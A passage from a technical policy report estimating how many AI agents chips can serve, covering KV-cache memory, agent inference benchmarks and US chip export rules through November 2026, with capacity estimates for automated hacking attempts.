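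If hacking agents do have the same proportions of steps and output tokens as TraceLab's sessions, an attempt that uses 100 million tokens consists of about 650 steps and 340,000 output tokens. An agent decoding 37 tokens per second would take two and a half hours to generate that output, compared with the earlier estimate of seven and a half hours, which assumed that 1% of the tokens were output.

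### While the agent waits for a tool

In TraceLab, tools took about 60% of the time between a user's request and the agent's final answer, and the model took about 40%. An operator who keeps every agent's cache in HBM while its tools run therefore uses more than half of the cache space for agents that aren't decoding. On the H200 server with 54 agents, about 32 would be waiting for tools at any moment, and their caches would fill 270 GB of HBM.

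Moving the caches to the server's ordinary memory frees space in HBM, but requires DRAM and a fast enough link between the GPU and the rest of the server. Quilici and colleagues give an example from ATOM, AMD's serving software, where reloading a 32,000-token cache from DRAM took about 0.32 seconds and recomputing it took about 2.5 seconds. In a test of vLLM with DeepSeek-V4, when the caches no longer fit in HBM, moving them to DRAM gave 82% more output than recomputing them. An operator who discards the caches saves both kinds of memory but needs more computation to rebuild them.

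The median tool call in TraceLab took 0.3 seconds, which is too short to justify moving a cache. But the 4% of calls that lasted more than a minute accounted for 85% of all tool time. An operator who could recognise those calls as they started could recover most of the idle memory by moving few caches.

A tool's name isn't enough to predict how long a call will take, because calls to the same tool vary so much in length. Tiwari and colleagues found the command itself more informative. In their examples, listing the files in a folder took 49 milliseconds, while a test run and a web request each took about 40 seconds or more. Their system uses such details to predict which agent will need its cache soonest. It also gives priority to requests whose caches are already in memory. Compared with vLLM's usual rules, it reduced evictions by a factor of up to 2 to 2.6 and completed sessions up to 3.5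 times as fast.

Pauses to wait for a person were longer, with a median of 1.4 minutes, and one in ten exceeded 20 minutes. Zhu and colleagues used the recorded pauses to calculate what would happen if a server deleted every cache after it had been idle for a fixed time.

| Time before deletion | Prefix cache hit rate | Idle cache storage, relative to active caches | Tokens processed per new token |
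|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 85.4% | 0.74 | 18.9 |
| 5 minutes | About 94% | About 1.9 | 7.4 |
| 1 hour | 98.6% | 5.07 | 1.8 |

Keeping caches for an hour instead of a minute requires seven times as much idle storage but reduces prefill about tenfold. An actor with plenty of memory can therefore manage with much slower arithmetic, and fast arithmetic can make up for having less memory, so a limit on only one leaves room to compensate with the other.

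AgentX gives a measured example of how extra HBM changes this balance. Its B200 and B300 servers ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with the same software and up to 3 TB of DRAM each, but the B300 has 50% more HBM.

| Eight-chip server | Sessions at once | Cached tokens that fit in HBM | Input found in HBM | Input found in DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 196 | 22 million | 73% | Nearly 20% |
| B300 | 384 | 43 million | 91% | 1.4% |

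The B300 server held 1.95 times as many cached tokens as the B200 server, close to the ratio of 2.04 predicted by the earlier memory formula. *FLINT* gives the size of this model's weights as 795 GB, which leaves 741 GB on a B200 server and 1,509 GB on a B300 server. Memory left after loading the weights is thus a good predictor of how much context a server can hold.

Memory capacity is a worse predictor of total output. Quilici and colleagues report that the two servers performed similarly after adjusting for cost, and that the B300's extra memory mainly let it reach a somewhat higher maximum performance. Holding twice as many sessions doesn't double the rate at which the chips can read the sessions' caches or process new tokens.

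Software can change memory needs more than a new chip does. ATOM's cache hit rate for DeepSeek-V4 on one AgentX workload was originally 5.6%, because the program usually discarded a small piece of each cache that was needed to use the rest. Correcting this raised the hit rate to 96.5% on the same workload. Another program, LMCache, cut the storage needed per token of DeepSeek-V4 context almost twentyfold by keeping only the parts that a later step could use.

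### Ordinary processors and host memory

None of the four accelerator measures covers the DRAM in those AgentX servers, yet storing caches there greatly reduced prefill. On the B200 server, about 7% of the input needed prefill. The share would have been about 27% if the server had recomputed everything it fetched from DRAM. Quilici and colleagues say this kind of storage works best when the DRAM set aside for caches is 1.5 to 3 times as large as the cache space in HBM.

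DRAM can only partly replace HBM. An H200 server could run DeepSeek V4 with a few agents at a time, and at that load it was competitive with the B200 on performance per dollar. With many agents, it ran short of HBM, and fetching caches from DRAM made the delays unreasonable. On AMD's chips, the problem was that vLLM had to copy caches from DRAM to the GPU in many small transfers until a recent version of AMD's software. On one model tested, none of AMD's best results used DRAM storage, while all of NVIDIA's best results above 20 simultaneous sessions did.

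Ordinary processors (CPUs) run the tools. If agents spend 60% of their working time waiting for tools, a server running 100 agents has about 60 tool calls running at any moment. If each call kept one processor core busy, the server would need about 60 cores. The real number could be far lower, because elapsed time is a poor measure of processor work. In the Codex calls with detailed timings, 89% of execution time was spent in a tool that sends input to a command already running or waits for it to finish. That command might be compiling a large program or just waiting for a website.

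The tools also don't have to run near the GPUs. Claude Code and Codex usually run them on the developer's own computer. A hacking agent could run its commands on a cheap rented server, or on a machine it has already broken into. A count of CPUs in AI data centres would miss all of these machines.

Serving the model also requires CPUs to split each request into tokens, find the server that holds the right cache and pass every output token back to the user. For a long conversation, one NVIDIA program spent an average of 185 milliseconds on processing that included splitting the text again at every turn. Its engineers reduced this to 11 milliseconds by reusing earlier results. Quilici and colleagues also found that NVIDIA's Dynamo can become the bottleneck on large racks. Its routing work increases with the number and length of the conversations in progress, even if the agents write very little.

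Efforts to measure the CPU side have only begun. Roach (2026), in *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI*, tries to measure agent throughput without a GPU. The GPU benchmarks described next replace tools with timed pauses, so how fast the CPU runs tools does not affect their scores.

### Benchmarks that replay sessions

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, launched the AA-AgentPerf benchmark in June 2026. The company recorded three open-weight models resolving issues in public code repositories. The benchmark replays these sessions with an increasing number of simulated agents until the system becomes too slow. According to the company's *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the original procedure doubled the number of agents until the system missed a target, then narrowed down the highest number that still met it.

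The targets came from the speeds that commercial services offered at the time. For DeepSeek V4 Pro there were three levels:

- 20 tokens per second, with the first token within 10 seconds
- 60 tokens per second, with the first token within 5 seconds
- 180 tokens per second, with the first token within 3 seconds

Three-quarters of requests had to reach the required output speed, and 95% had to meet the limit on waiting time. These requirements are reasonable for a product with paying customers, but an attacker working through a long list of undefended targets could accept much lower speeds and run more agents on the same chips.

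AgentX, which SemiAnalysis launched in August, replays its 393 sessions with their original pauses, capped at five minutes. Each run keeps a fixed number of sessions going for an hour, and the results show how total output changes with each user's speed, rather than for a single target speed. To protect privacy, SemiAnalysis replaced the real text with artificial text of the same length that repeats in the same places.

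| | TraceLab | AgentX | AA-AgentPerf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of sessions | 43 developers | SemiAnalysis staff | Models resolving public code issues |
| Input per request | Median about 120,000 tokens | Median 142,000 | Mean about 27,000, maximum about 131,000 |
| Output per request | Median 214 tokens | Median 444 | Median about 150 |
| Pause for tools | Median 0.3 seconds, some over an hour | Median 3.8 seconds between turns | Median about 1 second, maximum 5 |

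AA-AgentPerf's contexts are shorter than those of real users, with an average input about a sixth of TraceLab's 154,000 tokens. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, no simulated tool call lasts longer than five seconds, so the system never has to keep a cache through a long tool call or a long break by the user. Its agent counts for servers with little memory are therefore probably too high. AgentX is closer to the recorded sessions in both respects.

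### The June results and the specifications

For the target of 20 tokens per second, NVIDIA reports 61,400 agents per megawatt on racks of GB300s and 2,600 on H200s. A blog post, *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck*, gives more exact figures, 61,354 and 2,594, and adds 21,053 for a single B300 server. The B300 figure is less certain because this second-hand source is the only one for it. NVIDIA's technical post gives the target as 30 tokens per second, but Artificial Analysis and another NVIDIA announcement give it as 20.

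An agent used about 16 watts on a GB300 rack and 385 watts on an H200. These figures include only the power drawn by the GPUs and their HBM during the test, not by CPUs, networking or cooling.

NVIDIA also reports 57.5 agents per GPU for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200. The GB300 therefore supports 41 times as many agents per chip, but 24 times as many per megawatt because each chip draws more power. The per-chip ratio is the right one for counting smuggled chips, and the per-megawatt ratio for estimating capacity from a data centre's electricity supply.

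The table below compares the results with the specifications in the previous section. The memory left per chip assumes 795 GB of weights and one copy of the model per server or rack.

| | B300 relative to H200 | GB300 rack relative to B300 | GB300 rack relative to H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per megawatt | 8.1 | 2.9 | 24 |
| Agents per chip | Not reported | Not reported | 41 |
| Peak dense 8-bit FLOP/s | 2.3 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
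| Memory bandwidth | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Memory capacity | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Memory left per chip after weights | 4.5 | Up to 1.5 | Up to 6.7 |
| Speed of fast links | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Chips joined by fast links | 1 | 9 | 9 |

No single-chip specification comes close to the 41-fold gap. The memory left after loading the model's weights comes closest, but still falls short by a factor of six. Peak FLOP/s does better if one counts 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips support and the H200 does not. By that count, a B300's peak is about seven times the H200's.

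The comparison between the GB300 rack and the B300 is more informative because the chips have the same memory and NVIDIA configured both systems. The rack's lead of 2.9 most likely comes from its fast links across 72 chips. This advantage depends on the model, though. With MiniMax M3, which has 432 billion parameters, Quilici and colleagues found that single servers of B200s and B300s gave more output for their cost than the racks did. This was partly because Dynamo was slow and no one had tuned the software to spread this model over many chips.

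The H200 result is harder to trust. NVIDIA submitted the configurations for the B300 and GB300, but Artificial Analysis built the ones for the H200 and AMD's MI355X, and it warns that those two configurations may have more room for improvement.

A rough calculation supports the warning. An H200 server has about 42 GB of memory per chip left after loading DeepSeek V4 Pro, or about 30 GB per agent at 1.4 agents per chip. The cache sizes in the AgentX tests imply that even a 131,000-token context needs only about 4.5 GB. Bandwidth shouldn't have limited the server to so few agents either. Eight H200s take about 21 milliseconds to read all 795 GB of weights, and the speed target allows 50 milliseconds per token. Real systems often fall well short of such limits, but the gap here seems unusually large. One possible cause is a configuration that stores a copy of every cache on every chip, which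 would use up most of the spare memory with the longest contexts.

AMD's results support the same conclusion. The blog post lists the MI355X at 3,551 agents per megawatt, about a sixth of the B300's figure. Yet in August, on the same model in AgentX, the MI355X for a time matched the B200 on performance per dollar, with vLLM running on the NVIDIA chip. On another model, GLM 5.3, SemiAnalysis found the B300 only 6% ahead of the MI355X per chip when each user received 82 tokens per second. Neither comparison uses AA-AgentPerf's metric, but a sixfold difference in hardware should have shown more clearly in both.

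NVIDIA's lead over AMD in output per chip grows as agents get faster. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Chip Comparison* reports that a GB200 rack produces 1.6 times as much output per chip as the MI355X at 145 tokens per second per user, and 3.5 times as much at 198. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* attributes NVIDIA's advantage at high speeds to AMD's software and expects that to change. Such results therefore depend on the software engineering done for each chip as well as on the hardware. An actor with enough skill could get much more from an H200 than the June figure suggests, and one without it would get less than reported from any chip.

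### Later results

NVIDIA puts the GB300 rack at up to 15 times the H200's output per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro in AgentX, compared with 24 times as many agents in June. The two benchmarks measure output and power differently, so better H200 software may explain only part of the change. On Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the gap is about 80-fold. That model doesn't fit on a single server of B200s or H200s, and developers have done little to tune it for the older chips. The H200's disadvantage therefore depends more on the model's size than on the chip's specifications.

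NVIDIA has also tested its newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, running DeepSeek V4 Pro for agents that each receive 160 tokens per second. It measured up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt. In November, NVIDIA (2026) reported that the same rack led the first round of another agentic benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints.

Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-AgentPerf*, now leads with total throughput per megawatt instead of agents per megawatt, and uses a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Throughput now includes every input token, even those the server reads from its cache. Inputs average 27,000 tokens and the median output is 150, so almost all the tokens counted are input. A server could double its score by serving longer contexts from its cache without its agents generating any more output. Converting the new figures into numbers of agents therefore requires knowing how many input tokens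 each agent uses.

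## What US chip export rules show about each measure

Export rules rely on numbers from chip specification sheets because customs officers can't run an agent benchmark on every shipment. Since October 2022, the US government has limited interconnect speed, arithmetic speed, arithmetic per unit of chip area and memory bandwidth, in various combinations. Chip companies design products to stay just inside these limits, and the chips NVIDIA built in response show what each limit left out.

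### Interconnect speed, October 2022

The first rule restricted chips rather than particular buyers. Controls aimed only at military buyers would not have worked because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives its military access to the best commercial AI, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

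A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on peak speed times bit length, an early form of TPP, and could also transfer at least 600 GB of data per second to and from other chips. Traffic to memory did not count towards the second limit. NVIDIA's best-selling A100 reached both limits, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB per second. NVIDIA cut the links to 400 GB per second and sold the result in China as the A800, then did the same to the H100 and called it the H800.

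CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faults officials for relying too much on interconnect speed, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after sale. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours by its own account.

The limit did even less to restrict inference. The H800 has the same arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and memory capacity as the H100, so a model that fits on one chip runs equally fast on either. Slower links matter only when a model is split across chips, and even then they often add little delay. For example, eight H100s can hold three of the Llama 405B agents described earlier and take about 22 milliseconds to write one token for each agent. By a rough calculation, the H800's slower links would add about a tenth of a millisecond.

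### TPP and performance density, October 2023

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect limit and set limits on TPP and on performance density (TPP per square millimetre of processor). The density limit was meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small, efficient ones.

A data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A lower band starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Exporters could sometimes ship chips in that band to China after notifying the government. The H800 was far above every limit, and NVIDIA designed three replacements.

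| Chip | TPP | Processor area (mm²) | Density | Limit it narrowly avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | None |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 294 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

A chip with the H20's TPP needs a processor of at least 740 square millimetres to stay under a performance density of 3.2. The H100's processor was already large enough, so NVIDIA could use it in the H20 with far less usable arithmetic performance. The rule didn't limit memory, so NVIDIA gave the H20 20% more memory capacity than the H100 and 19% more bandwidth. It also restored the links to 900 GB per second because the interconnect limit had been removed.

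The 2023 rule therefore cut arithmetic per chip by 85%, as intended. A Chinese company that wanted to train a model needed nearly seven H20s to replace one H800. But the H20 was probably better than the H800 for running a large model for a few users, because eight H20s can hold DeepSeek-V3 in memory and eight H800s can't.

### Memory sold on its own, December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) was the next rule, and the first to control memory. It requires exporters to have a licence to send China any HBM stack with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB per second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack delivers about 819 GB per second from roughly 110 square millimetres, a density of more than 7. The limit covered every kind of HBM in production at the time.

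The agency reasoned that HBM is essential to both training and inference at scale. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes the December measures as a continuation of the 2022 strategy, which aimed to keep China from getting advanced AI chips and the means to replace them. Huawei can design a processor and have it made in China, but it depended on foreign suppliers for HBM. Reuters reported in August 2024, before the rule came out, that Huawei, Baidu and others were already stockpiling HBM from Samsung.

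Measuring bandwidth per unit of area makes sense for a component because a buyer could otherwise replace one fast stack with several slow ones. But the limit didn't apply to HBM packaged with a processor, so a Chinese chipmaker's customers could still import 96 GB of HBM inside every H20, even though the chipmaker could no longer import the same amount separately.

### The H20 and the first limit on memory bandwidth, 2025

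In April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. NVIDIA told investors that officials had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. It also told them that it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion.

The government sent this requirement to companies by letter and did not publish the limits. According to press reports, Intel told its Chinese customers that a chip needed a licence if it had

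- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB per second,
- interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100 GB per second, or
- a total of at least 1,700 GB per second for the two together.

The H20's memory bandwidth is nearly three times the letters' memory bandwidth threshold. Its NVLink and host processor connections total about 1,028 GB per second, which is below the threshold for links. The letters therefore controlled the H20 because of its memory bandwidth, despite what officials had said about supercomputers.

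NVIDIA again designed products to fit the export rules. Reuters reported that the RTX Pro 6000D, a card for Chinese data centres, had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB per second. The RTX 5090 D V2, a gaming card for China, has 1,344 GB per second, down from 1,792 in the previous version. A limit on memory bandwidth can therefore affect gamers, which was also a drawback of a lower TPP limit in 2023.

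Three RTX Pro 6000Ds have slightly more total bandwidth than one H20. For models that fit on one card, a buyer can make up for the bandwidth limit with more cards, just as with TPP. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, the RTX Pro 6000Ds are a worse substitute because they lack NVLink and have to exchange results over slower connections for every token. A bandwidth limit is therefore most effective at restricting the use of large models at high speed, which is also where the H20 was strongest.

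The controls on the H20 lasted about three months. In July 2025, NVIDIA announced that the US government had promised to grant licences, and in August NVIDIA agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and sales remained small. For the rest of the year, China's policy probably restricted H20 imports more than US policy did.

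### The arguments over the H20

Opponents of the sales wanted the rules to take memory bandwidth into account. In July 2025, twenty former officials and AI specialists, including former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger, argued in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that the H20 was built to work around the TPP limit and was suited to inference, which was becoming a main source of AI capability. They also feared that its sale would worsen US chip shortages and support the Chinese military.

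NVIDIA and senior officials in the Trump administration replied that the H20 was several steps behind the best American chips. They said that if Chinese customers couldn't buy it, they would turn to Huawei, which would earn more revenue and improve its software. They also argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made this argument openly and described the H20 as only NVIDIA's fourth-best product.

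A million H20s equal about 150,000 H200s by arithmetic performance (TPP), about 680,000 by memory capacity and about 830,000 by bandwidth. The sales therefore look like a modest concession when measured by TPP, but they look comparable in scale to a leading American company's data centres when measured by bandwidth.

The benchmarks suggest that TPP understates the H20, as opponents of the sales argued, but that bandwidth overstates how many agents it can support. Supporters of the sales had a stronger argument that China could use Huawei chips instead, if Huawei could make enough of them. The December 2024 ban on selling loose HBM to China affects that supply, because a shortage of HBM limits how many good inference chips Huawei can produce. It is therefore hard to defend the ban while also defending H20 sales on the ground that China would have equivalent chips anyway.

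### Two limits together, January 2026

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the much stronger H200 to China, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The January rule put this into effect. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review by the Bureau of Industry and Security for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB per second.

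The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB per second, so officials seem to have set the limits just above it. The B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 GB per second. Either limit alone would have separated NVIDIA's main products into the same two groups.

The bandwidth limit would matter for a chip designed like the H20, with low arithmetic performance and very fast memory. But the limit only affects how officials review licence applications. Apart from letters to individual companies, the 2023 limits on TPP and density still determine whether a chip needs a licence. A new chip with a TPP of 2,300, a large processor and 8,000 GB per second of memory bandwidth would therefore need no licence under the published limits.

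The Bureau of Industry and Security closed some other gaps. Total DRAM bandwidth includes ordinary graphics memory as well as HBM, and any memory traffic left out of it counts as interconnect bandwidth. A manufacturer therefore can't keep memory traffic out of both figures by moving the memory off the package, but it could shift that traffic from DRAM bandwidth, which the rule caps, to interconnect bandwidth, which applicants only have to report. Applicants must also report memory capacity and power consumption, and explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch.

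More important, the policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so NVIDIA can't design a new chip just under the limits, with 20,900 TPP and 6,400 GB per second, and apply under the same terms. After three years of chips built to fit the limits, this is a simple remedy, but officials will have to change the policy whenever they want to approve a newer product.

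The rule also limits the total TPP of a product shipped to China to half the total TPP of the same product shipped to American customers. Because both totals are for the same chip, measuring them in bandwidth or units would give the same limit. The cap depends on US sales of the chip, not on how many agents China could run with it. If American customers had bought a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China, enough to run more than three million of the earlier DeepSeek-V3 agents.

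Several conditions restrict how buyers use the chips, and these fit training better than inference. A cloud company that receives the chips must not transfer model weights trained on them to undisclosed users, or give military users access to an algorithm trained on them. These two rules don't cover a customer who rents the chips to run a model downloaded from the internet, because the customer isn't training anything. Only the general bans on military and weapons use and the checks on customers apply.

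The rule's stated purpose was to protect American supply and keep China's computing capability below that of the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule came alongside higher tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds. As Covington explains, every shipment must go through a laboratory in the United States, so chips made abroad would presumably incur a 25% import tariff on the way to China. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

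Chips that remained forbidden under the new policy were still in demand. In November, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s. China was running short of both its sources of NVIDIA computing, chips rented abroad and cards that comply with the rules.

### Counting TPP in data centres, November 2026

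Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips that they weren't allowed to buy. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever it operates. But the Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud is not an export, according to the law-firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

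The rule that took effect on November 19 narrows this exception. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in any of these places. The limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work as a single system.

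*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says in its summary that the aim is to hinder companies in those countries from training advanced models. Its later explanation refers to "training or running" such models and lists weapons development, cyber-espionage, disruptive cyberattacks and disinformation among the dangers. Inference is therefore part of the stated reason for the rule, but the rule measures computing power only in TPP.

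A total of 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second, or about 758 H200s, which together have 3,640 TB per second of memory bandwidth and 107 TB of memory. The table gives the largest number of each chip that stays within the limit. The last column multiplies that number by each chip's output on DeepSeek R1 in the earlier benchmark comparison, measured at 45 to 50 tokens per second per user.

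| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips within the limit | Total bandwidth (TB/s) | Total memory (TB) | Tokens per second, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 5,067 | 20,270 | 486 | About 1.2 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 2,540 | 61 | 0.6 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 3,630 | 107 | 1.3 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 2,660 | 64 | 1.7 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 1,780 | 64 | 1.3 |

At equal TPP, the H20s have 5.6 times the bandwidth of the H200s and 4.6 times the memory, while the B300s have only half the H200s' bandwidth, mostly because their fast 4-bit arithmetic raises their TPP. Yet total output is similar for every chip except the H100, which needs two servers to hold the model. The H20 figure is rough because it assumes a third of an H100's output and comes from different tests. TPP seems to predict a data centre's bulk output better than bandwidth does, at least for this model and with inputs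 that the chips have to process in full.

Agents reuse most of their input, which should favour the H20s. The limit allows at most 94 full eight-chip servers of H200s or 633 of H20s, which can be compared using the earlier estimates for agents with 120,000 tokens of context.

| Model and cache | H200 agents | H20 agents | H20 output as a multiple of H200 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit cache | 10,200 | 14,600 | 1.0 |
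| DeepSeek-V3, 16-bit cache | 5,100 | 7,000 | 1.7 |
| Llama 405B, 16-bit cache | 1,000 | 3,200 | 3.9 |

Where arithmetic limits both chips, equal TPP gives equal output by definition. Where reading memory is the limit, the H20s produce much more. The difference therefore depends on the model, and a regulator who sets a limit in advance can't know which models people will run. But an operator would have to buy 6.7 times as many H20s, which together would draw nearly four times as much power.

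### Does the rule cover the H20?

The November rule apparently does not cover the H20. According to Morrison Foerster, the control applies to chips in export category 3A090, excluding HBM sold separately, and to computers and related products in associated categories. Category 3A090 contains the 2023 limits on TPP and density, and the H20 falls just below them. Morrison Foerster's overview of the rule mentions no change to those limits. If they still stand, a foreign data centre could provide a Chinese company with 5,000 or even 50,000 H20s without triggering the new requirement.

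The April 2025 letters required a licence to send H20s to China and other embargoed countries, not to use them in a data centre in, say, Japan. NVIDIA has moved on to newer products, so large new H20 data centres outside China are unlikely. The gap matters more for future chips, because a company could design one that stays below the limits and so counts as zero towards the 12,000,000, whatever its memory bandwidth.

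### What the threshold allows

The threshold is strict for training the largest models. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide chip controls that the government never enforced, would have controlled the weights of some models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Running at full 16-bit speed, 758 H200s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. Based on the chip-hours DeepSeek reported, they could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about five months.

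For inference, the same number of chips is a lot, enough to support about 5,000 DeepSeek-V3 agents with 16-bit caches, or seven times as many as took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If a 100-million-token hacking attempt has the same mix of steps as TraceLab's recorded coding sessions, it occupies an eight-chip H200 server for about nine minutes at theoretical peak speed. The 94 servers could then make about 15,000 attempts a day, though real systems might manage a third of that, or 5,000. H20s with the same total TPP could make about 18,000 a day at peak, only slightly more than the H200s, because rebuilding lost caches takes so much arithmetic. If the operator never lost a cache, the figures would rise to about 35,000 for the H200s and 49,000 for the H20s.

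As Morrison Foerster describes the limit, separate data centres that don't share work are not added together. Ten unrelated cloud companies could therefore each rent 757 H200s to the same Chinese customer without reaching it. Splitting up the chips would hamper training but barely affect hacking attempts that run independently of each other. Adding up TPP by customer instead of by data centre would fit inference better, but each cloud company would then have to know what its competitors were renting out.

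The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, however much computing power they use, because the Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't consider them the same kind of threat. Their chip use looks similar to that of other AI systems when measured by total TPP or bandwidth, so the rule has to separate them by purpose. Checking that purpose in a working data centre requires monitoring.

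A separate part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send any quantity of covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that officials consider the risk of diversion from these countries higher than normal. For a small buyer there, the location of the chips now matters more than their performance.

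### How the industry responded

Companies began to act before the rule appeared. In early November, NVIDIA imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on partners that rent out its chips abroad, according to Downing. After the rule took effect, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reported that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had been told to suspend shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, adds that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips and that banks had put loans on hold.

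No earlier rule had led companies to stop shipments on this scale without first offering a redesigned chip. One reason may be that a manufacturer can't avoid a limit on total TPP by making each chip slower, unless the chip drops out of category 3A090. A customer who wants more computing power has to find another supplier or another kind of chip.

How much the rule reduces China's inference capacity depends on how many chips had already reached the country. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted NVIDIA chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If these were all H200s, each using about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, there would be about a million of them. That would be enough to reach the November threshold 1,400 times over.

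The public evidence for SemiAnalysis's estimate comes from trade statistics. China records importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan records exporting to China. Part of this gap is expected, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where they go first, and the figures include servers without AI chips. But servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which points to AI hardware. The estimate is uncertain because SemiAnalysis sells data on the chip market and its total also relies on private sources.

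According to the article, Chinese companies may also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The November rule applies to exports and to transfers in other countries, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States.

### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would settle whether the government may control rented computing power at all. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the policy research institute IAPS, says the bill would clarify the Bureau of Industry and Security's authority over cloud access, and criticises the Senate version for defining cloud services too narrowly. The bill addresses who may use controlled chips remotely, so the agency would still choose the hardware measure.

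If officials set quotas under such a law, they would probably start with TPP, as they have before. The AI Diffusion Rule gave many countries a quota of 790,000,000 TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. The quota is about 66 times the threshold for a single data centre in the November rule, which formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

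At least one proposal in Congress, the GAIN AI Act that senators introduced in 2025, did include bandwidth limits. It would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. Its definition of an advanced chip combined the 2023 limits on TPP and density with the three bandwidth figures from the April 2025 letters. A chip had to meet only one of these tests, so the H20 would have counted as advanced because of its memory bandwidth. The Senate included the proposal in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final bill in December 2025.

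## Chips and machines that the standard measures misjudge

Every chip in the benchmark comparisons has the same basic design, a large processor with HBM beside it. The four measures tend to rise together among such chips, which is partly why TPP predicts output better than expected for a score that ignores memory. Other designs give up nearly all of one property to get more of another.

Dividing a machine's memory bandwidth by its memory capacity gives the number of times per second it can read its entire memory. If a conventional model filled that memory, that number would also be the most tokens per second one user could get.

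| Machine | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Memory capacity | Links to other chips | Full reads of memory per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 TB/s | 141 GB | 900 GB/s | 34 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 9,600 | 150 TB/s, all SRAM | 0.5 GB | 2,500 GB/s | 300,000 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | Probably 200,000 or more | 21,000 TB/s, all SRAM | 44 GB | About 150 GB/s | 480,000 |
| Rubin CPX (planned) | Close to a standard Rubin GPU's | No figure | 168 GB | 1,000–1,500 GB/s | No figure |
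| One stack of high-bandwidth flash | None | 1.6–2 TB/s | 512–1,024 GB | None | 2–3 |
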